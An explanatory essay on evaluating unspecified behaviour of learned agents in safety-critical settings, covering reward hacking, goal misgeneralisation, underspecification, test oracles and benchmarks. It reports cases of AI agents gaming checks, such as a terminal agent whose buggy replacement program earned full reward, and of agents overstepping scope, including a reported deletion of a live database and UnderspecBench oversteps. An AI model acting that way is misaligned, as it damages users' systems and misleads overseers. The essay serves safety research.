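# Evaluating unspecified behaviour of learned agents in safety-critical settings

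## What unspecified behaviour is and why it has to be assessed

A learned agent is a system that chooses its actions by a rule acquired through training rather than written by hand. Examples include robot controllers, driving systems and language models that operate software tools. The programmer of an ordinary controller writes its rules directly, such as cutting the motor if the distance sensor reads less than half a metre. For a learned agent, the developer sets up a training process that produces the rule, which researchers call the policy. A policy maps what the agent observes, such as camera images or the text of a request, to what it does. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose output depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts.

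A policy returns an action for every input, so a learned agent acts even in situations its designers never described. Unspecified behaviour is what the agent does where the specification does not settle what it should do. The specification is everything the designers stated about wanted behaviour, in requirements, reward, examples or instructions. Some unspecified behaviour is harmless and some is welcome, but it is difficult to identify the harmful kind before the agent is given a task where errors can hurt someone.

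### How an agent comes by its policy

Much of the research on this subject uses reinforcement learning. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward. One complete run of the task is called an episode, or rollout. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents some very simple examples, in which the agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most ten by ten cells. The agent loses one point per step and gains fifty for reaching the goal cell. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or after a hundred steps. The agent is not given a route, but shorter routes score higher, so training shifts the policy towards them over many episodes. Other agents learn by imitating human demonstrations, and language models also learn from text and human ratings.

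Suppose a company trains a robot in this way to carry crates from shelves to a loading bay. The reward adds points for deliveries and subtracts them for delay and collisions. Written requirements set a speed limit and a minimum distance from people. Then a drum leaks oil over part of an aisle, and none of the requirements covers liquids. The robot may stop, go round the oil, or drive on at full speed and slide into a rack where somebody is working. If it goes round, the company has seen it do so once but does not know why it did, or whether it would do the same tomorrow.

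### Four routes to unspecified behaviour

No requirement covers the situation in the warehouse. Designers often leave such gaps because the missing requirement seems too obvious to write down. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot told to move a box. People also want it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone on the way, but a full list of such requirements would take a lot of work to write and would still be brittle. Requirements can also be hard to gather. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for machines with learned components are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and the unwritten expectations of experts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the term "specification uncertainty" for a related condition, in which designers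 could state their preferences given enough time but have had almost none, so they do not yet know which statement would capture them.

Conventional machines also have unspecified behaviour. The method in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) builds a simplified model of an existing system, then checks how the system behaves under conditions its requirements don't cover. This check still requires a test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an observed response was acceptable.

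Sometimes a requirement exists but training never expressed it. A company's safety manual may require robots to stop at spilled liquid, while the training simulator had only dry floors and the reward had no term for spills. The tester has an oracle, because the manual specifies what the robot should do. But the manual doesn't influence the policy, and an oily floor is out of distribution, meaning that it differs from the situations in the policy's training examples. Leike and colleagues reproduced this mismatch by giving each test board two scores, a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that also counts safety. On one board, a box blocks the short path, and an agent that takes this path pushes the box somewhere it can never be pushed back from. A longer path avoids the problem. The reward counts only steps and arrival, while the hidden score also subtracts up to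 ten points for a stranded box. Two standard learning algorithms learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm had a way to supply the missing rule.

Training may also express a requirement without determining how the agent will respond. Suppose the simulator puts a yellow warning sign beside every spill. A policy that avoids wet floors and one that avoids yellow signs then earn the same reward in training and the same score in any test that uses that simulator. This is underspecification, in which many different policies fit the training and test data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents the policy with weights θ as f(θ). Two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on the training data while f(θ₁) and f(θ₂) act differently on new data. Which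 one training produces depends on the learning method's tendencies and on chance, including the random initial weights. If the policy remains competent in situations outside training but pursues an unintended goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

An agent can also find an unforeseen strategy in a situation that its designers know well. *Why?* (2021), a work on tools for explaining trained agents, describes a simulated robot that has to collect two boxes and can carry both, but fetches them one at a time. Querying the policy showed that it picks up a box only when the robot is carrying nothing, and that its estimate of future reward drops slightly for a second pickup. Whether making two trips matters depends on facts outside the task, such as whether people cross the robot's path. Unforeseen strategies aren't necessarily bad. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe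 for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a learner might reduce risk in ways that no human could have predicted, and that excessive constraints could make a system less safe overall.

### The contrast with a wrong specification

Behaviour can also go wrong because the designers asked for the wrong thing, and this calls for a different remedy. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) draws on a distinction by the software engineers Zave and Jackson. Domain properties, D, are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The specification, S, prescribes what the machine must do (a narrower use of the word than the one above). The requirements, R, are what people want to be true as a result. A sound design satisfies

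D, S ⊨ R

which means that in the assumed surroundings, a machine that meets its specification brings about what people want. A car that detects every pedestrian crossing and brakes for it protects pedestrians, provided that the crossings are visible.

This relation fails at S when the specification is wrong. If the company rewards its robot for each crate that crosses the loading line, the robot can meet S perfectly by carrying one crate back and forth over the line, without delivering anything. Researchers call this reward hacking: the agent does exactly what its designers asked, but "in a way that no one expects or wants" (*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, 2022). A better reward would fix this problem, but it would not help with the robot that avoids yellow signs, because that robot's reward was correct from the start.

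The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, so a reward for moving boxes also covers the vase and assigns a broken one a value of zero. That reward is wrong as a complete statement of what people want, but it could also be read as a partial statement that leaves open how to treat vases. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes the partial reading. The researchers argue that designers write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward can mislead an agent on a new type of terrain. Their agent therefore treats the reward as evidence about what the designers want and plans cautiously where that evidence is weak.

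### Why requirement-based engineering has difficulty

Conventional safety engineering tries to leave as little behaviour unspecified as possible. In aviation, engineers start from requirements on the aircraft, derive requirements on each system and then on each item of hardware or software, and show at every step that the lower level covers the higher one. This makes it easier to spot code that no requirement explains. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a talk on airborne software, observes that unintended behaviour in such software can be traced to specific places, such as particular lines of code, whereas in a learned system it may emerge from the training data.

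In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that the upper levels of the process still work, but the links break at the trained component. The component's lowest-level requirements are the learned algorithm itself, which may be a network with thousands of weights that nobody can trace to a higher purpose. Measures of test coverage fail as well. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

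Agents that act over time are also harder to assess because one action in one state is seldom safe or unsafe by itself. A slight left turn, for example, can begin an overtaking manoeuvre or a collision. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) therefore recommends analysing sequences of steps, which makes the requirements on the agent overlap with those on the whole system. Numerical safety targets are also hard to apply to individual components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds that aviation guidance does not explain how to derive performance requirements for a learned component from a safety target.

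One proposed way to address unspecified behaviour directly is to require innocuity, which means that any part of an implementation not needed for the intended behaviour must have no unacceptable impact. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue for innocuity in a hypothetical aircraft whose neural networks help align it with the runway after touchdown. Since nobody can reliably single out "parts" of a network, they list the ways the component can fail and assign each to a requirement, either on the component or on equipment downstream. For instance, the flight management system must announce a failure when three sources of steering data disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This makes it a runtime monitor, a component that watches the agent in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback.

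The argument depends on how complete the list of failures is. Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems, and that a network could always give a wrong answer to an ordinary input it wasn't trained on.

Regulators have so far moved cautiously. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept only learned components that fall outside the two most demanding assurance levels and that developers trained offline on labelled examples. This excludes reinforcement learning. According to the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group is still drafting a European aviation standard for machine learning, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish its analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning in June 2027.

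### Robust generalisation and three kinds of luck

Suppose the warehouse robot does steer round the oil. It may have done so by luck, but the company would like to conclude that the robot has achieved robust generalisation, meaning that it succeeds across a whole stated class of situations, including untrained ones, for reasons that will persist. This claim means little unless the class is stated. For a product, the natural starting point is the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as indoor floors in normal lighting.

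The robot may have passed by luck, because the few trials run happened to miss its failures. Let the failure probability p be the chance that an episode drawn from a stated distribution of situations ends in failure. The robot then passes n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a hundred, it passes fifty trials about 60 per cent of the time. Running more trials makes such luck less likely, but only for the distribution they are drawn from. For example, trials with only water spills don't measure the failure rate for oil spills.

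A trained copy may behave well through luck in training, when an equally good copy from the same procedure would not. Developers can detect this by repeating the procedure from different random starting weights and exposing each new copy to the same spills, but not by testing one robot, even over a thousand flawless trials. Workers only meet the copy that the company installs, and its test record remains valid for the tested situations whatever the other copies do. But disagreement between copies is a sign of underspecification and gives reason to doubt the installed copy in untested situations. The company will probably also retrain its robot, and the old record does not automatically apply to the new version. The FAA expects each new version of a learned system to undergo safety assurance for this kind of reason.

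The yellow sign is a coincidental cue, a feature that accompanied the right answer in training or testing and that the agent follows instead. As long as the sign and the spill appear together, the agent will keep doing well in further trials, and every retrained copy may follow the sign too. To expose the cue, the tester needs an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor in a test to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The tester can remove the sign and leave the oil, or put a sign on a dry floor. Shah and colleagues did the equivalent with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order beside an expert partner. When they substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. However, interventions test only the cues that somebody thought to vary.

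### What makes a setting safety-critical

A setting is safety-critical when errors in it can injure people or cause other serious harm. In aviation, for example, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which gives guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, equivalent to about one event in 114,000 years of continuous flight, or less. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

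Developers cannot afford to demonstrate such low rates through trials alone. They have to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case has to cover situations missing from the requirements, because even very rare ones can push the failure rate above the limit. If such a situation arises once in a million flight hours, and the agent responds to it catastrophically one time in a hundred, the rate of catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the permitted rate.

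## How to judge a response that nobody specified

A limit on catastrophic failures is only useful if somebody can recognise a catastrophic response when it happens. In a test, this is the job of the test oracle. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)) ∈ {0, 1}

Here x is a test case, π is the policy, and exec(x, π) is the sequence of states and actions that follows when the policy runs. TC is a criterion that assigns the sequence 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, such as a breach of a safety rule. Unspecified behaviour has no TC, so a tester can log every movement the warehouse robot makes around the oil and still have no rule for scoring the log.

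Comparing the robot's response with an expected one would be too strict, because going round the oil, stopping and calling for help, or fetching crates from another aisle first could all be fine. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language-model agents, which may answer one request in several equally acceptable ways. What counts as acceptable can also depend on who is asking.

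A high score can be just as misleading. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to study a program for comparing software version numbers and write a replacement. The program had a bug that made it report success for every comparison, including false ones. The agent identified the bug, wrote a replacement that also reported success every time, and received full reward because the checker only tested whether the two programs agreed. Similarly, many driving simulators fail a car only if it leaves its lane. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues show a car that runs a red light and passes the test.

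### Limits on harm

Some outcomes are bad in almost any situation, so a tester can prohibit them without foreseeing the situation. A rule that the robot must not hit anyone applies in an oily aisle even if the person who wrote the rule never thought about oil. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example that a software agent should never delete a file before backing it up. To check this rule, the tester needs the order of the agent's steps as well as the final state. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise argues that oracles for agents have to take account of the path the agent took.

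Whether an action is harmful often depends on context. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg, which may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built a collection of such cases called ASIMOV, partly from hospital injury reports and partly from photographs to which an image model had added hazards. They generated written rules from the cases and measured how often a model applying the rules agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. Automatic amendments to one set of rules raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the best result was 84.3 per cent.

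That leaves disagreement in about one case in six, which is a lot for an oracle in a safety-critical setting, although "undesirable" covers more than injury. Sermanet and colleagues also found that short, general rules depend more on the good judgement of the model applying them, while long, specific rules hold up better when that model is compromised. They don't recommend a universal set of rules, because rules have to fit local law, culture and administration.

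Harm limits have two other problems. A robot that never moves satisfies most of them, and a crash violates them even when no controller could have avoided it.

### Consistency between related situations

Even when nobody knows the right response, a tester may know how the responses to two situations should be related. The tester can then check for that relation, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates it with a program that computes factorials. A tester who doesn't know the factorial of 20 or 21 can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

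Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, applied the idea to five learned models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They took 1,864 simulated runs in which the robot had reached its goal and applied five changes to each, giving 9,320 pairs of original and changed runs. Three of the changes should leave the arm's path roughly as it was: replacing "pick" with "grab" in the instruction, adding an object away from the target, and slightly altering the brightness. The other two should change the path: telling the robot not to pick up the target, and moving the target.

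With a tolerance of 20 centimetres between paths, the relations flagged 1,991 cases that a check of the final goal had passed. These included unstable grasps, minor collisions and jerky motion. Adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in most comparisons. Because these changes are interventions, they can reveal that a policy relies on a coincidental cue, such as how cluttered the table is.

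However, the number of violations depends heavily on the tolerance, falling from 7,182 at 10 centimetres to 2,300 at 30. The researchers chose the three tolerances to sit near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so the totals largely reflect that choice. A slightly longer path is also not harmful in itself. For agents that work through software, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares end states rather than paths, so two descriptions of the same meeting should produce the same booking.

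Consistency also does not guarantee correct behaviour. *Gimitest* (2026) notes that satisfying these relations is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a warehouse robot passes the brightness test if it drives through oil at full speed in any lighting.

A tester can conclude more if one situation is plainly easier than the other. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, use a highway game in which a car has to avoid traffic. Let s be a traffic situation and t the same situation with one car removed. P(π, s) is the probability that policy π crashes from s, and P\*(s) is the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve. Removing a car cannot make the task harder, so P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). If the agent nevertheless crashes more often in t than in s, then

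P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

Some other policy would therefore crash less often in t, so the tester has shown that the agent is at fault without finding that policy. In the highway game, where the researchers could work out the right answers by other means, this oracle found an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 faulty situations. In a moon-landing game, they found that at least half of the agent's failures in the test pool were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have greatly overstated the number of faults.

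The method detects a fault only when the agent does better in the harder situation than in the easier one, so it misses an agent that crashes everywhere. It also requires a relation between the two situations. Eniser and colleagues supplied theirs by hand, while *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives relations automatically for classical planning problems.

### AIProbe and the independent planner

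Another way to establish fault is to check whether the task was possible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that does this in three steps.

AIProbe begins by varying the environment. The tester lists each adjustable feature and its permitted range. For example, a grid world with lava may be between 3 and 50 cells wide and contain any number of lava cells. AIProbe divides each range into equal intervals and draws a value from every interval. This method, called Latin hypercube sampling, spreads the tests evenly across each range. AIProbe chooses start and goal positions in the same way.

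A separate planner then tries to solve each task. It has the same actions as the agent but no access to the agent's policy or reward. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator and backtracks whenever it reaches a state listed as unacceptable, such as a crash. If it finds no solution, AIProbe runs a more systematic search to confirm that the task is impossible.

Finally, the agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. AIProbe attributes a failure on one of these tasks to the agent and an unsolvable task to the environment.

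The researchers generated 10,000 tests per random seed in each of five domains. In the lava world, an average of 6,815 of these were impossible. An agent with an accurate model solved all the others, but a plain count of failures would have made it look very poor. When the researchers hid the lava from the agent or removed the penalty for touching it, the agent failed about 2,138 of the solvable tests.

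In another domain, three agents must occupy three landmarks without colliding. The original agents made about 98 errors. The count rose to 3,373 when the reward no longer penalised collisions, 4,688 when the agents could not observe each other's positions, and 8,998 with both defects. AIProbe can thus detect the effects of a missing requirement, provided that the tester's own list of unacceptable states includes what the reward left out.

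In aircraft collision avoidance, the original agent made about 263 errors, but the deliberately damaged versions made only 96 to 125. Logs showed that the damaged agents flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep them clear of other aircraft. AIProbe compares only whether the agent and planner complete the task, so it cannot distinguish this accidental success from competent avoidance.

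AIProbe also needs a simulator that behaves identically each time. The researchers could not attribute failures in a walking-robot domain because its physics engine has small random variations. In the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. Even where the method works, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent. The planner can try moves and undo them, while the agent acts once on what it can observe, so an "agent error" may reflect missing information rather than a bad choice. Sampling evenly reduces the role of luck only for the listed features, so if nobody lists oil, the tests and the planner will both leave it out.

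### Panels of people

People can notice dangers that nobody listed, so one alternative is to show them what the agent did. Birchler and colleagues asked 50 participants to rate the safety of simulated drives from 1 to 5, on a screen and in virtual reality. Ratings varied with whether there were obstacles on the road and whether participants could control the car's speed, so a panel's judgment depends partly on how the tester presents the episode.

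Judges may also disagree with each other. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from records of real use, had two people grade 84 responses. Agreement beyond chance is usually measured by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two people reached only 0.31. A panel of AI judges reached 0.40 against the human grades, which makes it about as consistent with people as they were with each other. Its raw agreement of 81.0 per cent sounds better than it is. People passed so few responses that a judge who failed every one would have agreed with them 83.3 per cent of the time.

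People can legitimately disagree about some responses. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asks participants which of several robot actions they find appropriate and treats differences between them as preferences. To detect careless answers, it checks whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again. This works for questions of taste, such as whether a robot should greet people as it passes. But if a panel is split on whether the robot nearly hit somebody, one side has probably missed something, and a majority vote is a poor way to find out which.

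### Inverse reward design

All of these oracles judge an agent after it has acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agent itself should work out where its instructions are unreliable. In their main example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so she doesn't think about lava. The robot is then used on a map where 5 per cent of the cells are lava, and it may drive through them if it takes her reward literally.

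To use her reward as evidence, inverse reward design needs a model of how she came to write it. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote for each type of terrain and w\* the weights that would express what she wants. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

where φ(ξ) records the terrain along a route ξ. The expectation E covers the routes that the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃, and β represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. In other words, she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants on the map she has in mind.

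The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to w\*. No route on the training map touches lava, so a heavy penalty for lava fits the evidence as well as no penalty at all. The robot draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses a route by its worst case:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w · φ(ξ)

Some rewards in the sample penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

The same reasoning can protect against reliance on a coincidental cue. In one variant, two sensors agreed about every type of terrain in training, but on the new map one sensor classed some cells as the target while the other classed them as grass. A robot that took its reward function literally went to these cells. The robot that used inverse reward design remained uncertain about which sensor to trust, because training had not distinguished them, and chose a target on which both agreed. This only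 works if the agent represents the two cues as separate features and considers rewards that depend on either.

In harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings per cell. It still avoided lava more often than the literal robot, but did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier trained without examples of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

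Later research has pursued both caution and asking humans for help. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) continues the work on uncertain rewards, and Sermanet and colleagues cite methods that let robots seek human help in ambiguous situations. Language-model agents often don't ask, even though they can do so in words.

### UnderspecBench: scoring restraint

In 2026, an agent working on a rehearsal copy of a system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. Its instruction had not confined it to the rehearsal copy. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench to measure how agents handle such instructions. Its 69 tasks come from software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and each is modelled on a documented incident, vulnerability or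 tool behaviour.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 in total. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system (two levels). The least precise versions might identify the target only as "the old one", with several candidates present. The environment and the correct action stayed the same throughout, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the wording.

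For each task, the oracle lists what the agent should change and what it must leave alone. It compares the state of the system before and after the run. In a safe success, the agent changes only the intended target. An overstep means the agent acted on the wrong target, went beyond the necessary scope, or both. When the agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as presenting a plan without carrying it out. A human annotator agreed with 85 of 100 classifications.

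Ji and colleagues tested three models in three agent programs (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex), with confirmation prompts switched off. The table gives percentages of all runs, including some that ended in ways it doesn't list.

| Program and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 25.7 |
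| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |

When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the configuration. Vague targets led to the worst results. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe successes fell from 67.9 per cent with a fully named target to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest one. Even then, the agents acted on a guess in 36.4 to 81.3 per cent of runs.

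Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 per cent). They asked more often as the target became vaguer, perhaps because a missing target suggests an obvious question while a dangerous setting does not. Codex-5.1-mini also asked three times as often when the surrounding program was Codex as when it was OpenCode, possibly because Codex makes it easier to ask the user a question.

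The results also show why completion is a poor measure of safety. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted most often. The safe success rate is also incomplete, because it includes lucky guesses about which "old one" the user meant but excludes sensible questions. An agent that always asked would score zero on both successes and oversteps. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend training agents to ask when the target or scope is unclear and to act when the instruction is complete.

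Asking is the correct response when the answer could change which action is safe and the agent can safely wait. Neither condition always holds. A driverless taxi that stops for guidance at an accident may block an ambulance. Frequent questions also tire people. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The rates in the table may not apply to other models. The tasks are also simplified versions of real operations, where people often check commands before they run.

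### The objection that every oracle is a specification

A sceptic could argue that none of these methods judges unspecified behaviour, because each adds a specification of its own. Harm limits are themselves requirements. Metamorphic relations encode what the tester knows about the domain. AIProbe needs goals and a list of unacceptable states, panels apply their own standards, and somebody wrote the correct action for every task in UnderspecBench. Even inverse reward design assumes a set of rewards that Alice might have meant.

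A partial specification can be enough to rule out a harm, although the objection describes oracles correctly. The warehouse company doesn't need to know the best way past an oil spill to know that sliding into an occupied rack is unacceptable. Similarly, Eniser and colleagues could identify avoidable crashes without knowing the best driving policy. It is also much easier to say what is wrong with one recorded response than to list every situation in advance, and the company can turn that judgement into a requirement for the next version.

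However, the reply only covers harms that the oracle can detect. If the same team writes the requirements and the oracle, a danger that it overlooked will probably be missing from both. It therefore helps to combine oracles that draw on different knowledge, such as a planner and a panel of warehouse workers. Oracles can also be faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out that no test run checks the oracle it uses, so the oracle's errors go unnoticed. It proposes a remedy from mutation testing, in which engineers plant a known fault in a program to see whether their tests catch it. For the warehouse, this means deliberately damaging the oracle, for instance by deleting its rule about occupied racks, and checking that somebody notices before the robot's next test.

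## Experiments that train many agents

An oracle can confirm that the warehouse robot responded acceptably to the oil, but that behaviour may still be due to luck in training. To find out, the company has to train more copies, changing either one stage of the training or the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. Copies that match in ordinary tests but differ around oil are a sign of underspecification.

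### Copies that differ only in their random seed

The best-known experiments of this kind used classifiers and other predictors rather than agents, but the design is the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early data therefore determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 5 per cent. A fitting program may return either pair, depending on the value of D at which it starts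 its search.

The researchers looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained many copies of a model, confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on ordinary test data, and then ran stress tests, which measure properties that the ordinary test doesn't. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on another collection. The BiT copies shared this first stage and differed only in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

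| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered images, so the developer could not have found the most robust copy by picking the one that scored best on ordinary photographs.

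The ResNet-50 copies had similar average accuracy on ObjectNet, but two copies typically gave different labels to 50.9 per cent of its images, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the spread in the copies' scores with the spread they would expect if errors fell at random among the copies. The spread was larger than chance would explain on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203).

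They found similar results in medicine. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy between skin types, although for most types the researchers could not rule out sampling noise.

The seed can also affect how strongly a model relies on a coincidental cue. The researchers made 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, by running the first stage of training five times and fine-tuning each result twenty times. The copies had to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentences about people in various professions, where the wording settled the answer regardless of gender. The correlation between a copy's gender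 associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some copies therefore relied on the stereotype much more than others, despite their similar accuracy on the ordinary test.

### When copies vary little

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found much less of this variation in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or photographs from new wildlife cameras. Performance fell on all ten. But on eight of them, the performance of retrained copies varied only slightly more on the new data than on familiar data, with an average standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points on the new data and 2.0 on the familiar data.

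The training data may explain the difference. Each WILDS dataset covers several sources, such as different hospitals, and the researchers selected models using data from another source. A classifier that relied on the appearance of one hospital's slides would tend to do badly on the others during training. Ordinary ImageNet photographs do little to determine how a classifier handles pixelation, so the outcome depends on the seed. If this explanation is right, copies should diverge mainly where the training data lacked the relevant kind of variation.

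The WILDS averages are also less reassuring than they look. On the tissue slides, the standard deviation was 5.2 points for familiar hospitals and 6.4 for a new one, so the copies differed considerably at both. Some of the estimates may rest on as few as three copies. Koh and colleagues left out two datasets because these measure performance on a smaller group, which makes the results more variable, but safety assessments are often about such small groups. On one of the two datasets, which involves detecting toxic comments, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 points.

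Agreement between copies can also be misleading. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that different initial weights don't always produce significantly different models. They therefore force the models apart during training by adding a penalty,

cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

where ∇f₁(x) is the direction in which a small change to the input x most affects the first model's output, and ∇f₂(x) is the same for the second. The penalty is zero when these directions are at right angles, so it pushes the models to use different features. A second penalty keeps those features within the range of natural images. The method produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the image. Retraining with new seeds can thus reveal underspecification, but it can't rule it out.

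### The moved coin

Sometimes every copy has the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any copy that learned well would use them, and retrained copies would not disagree.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that shared a fault. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened across several random seeds, so luck in training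 does not explain it. The agents had all learned to follow a coincidental cue, the coin's usual position.

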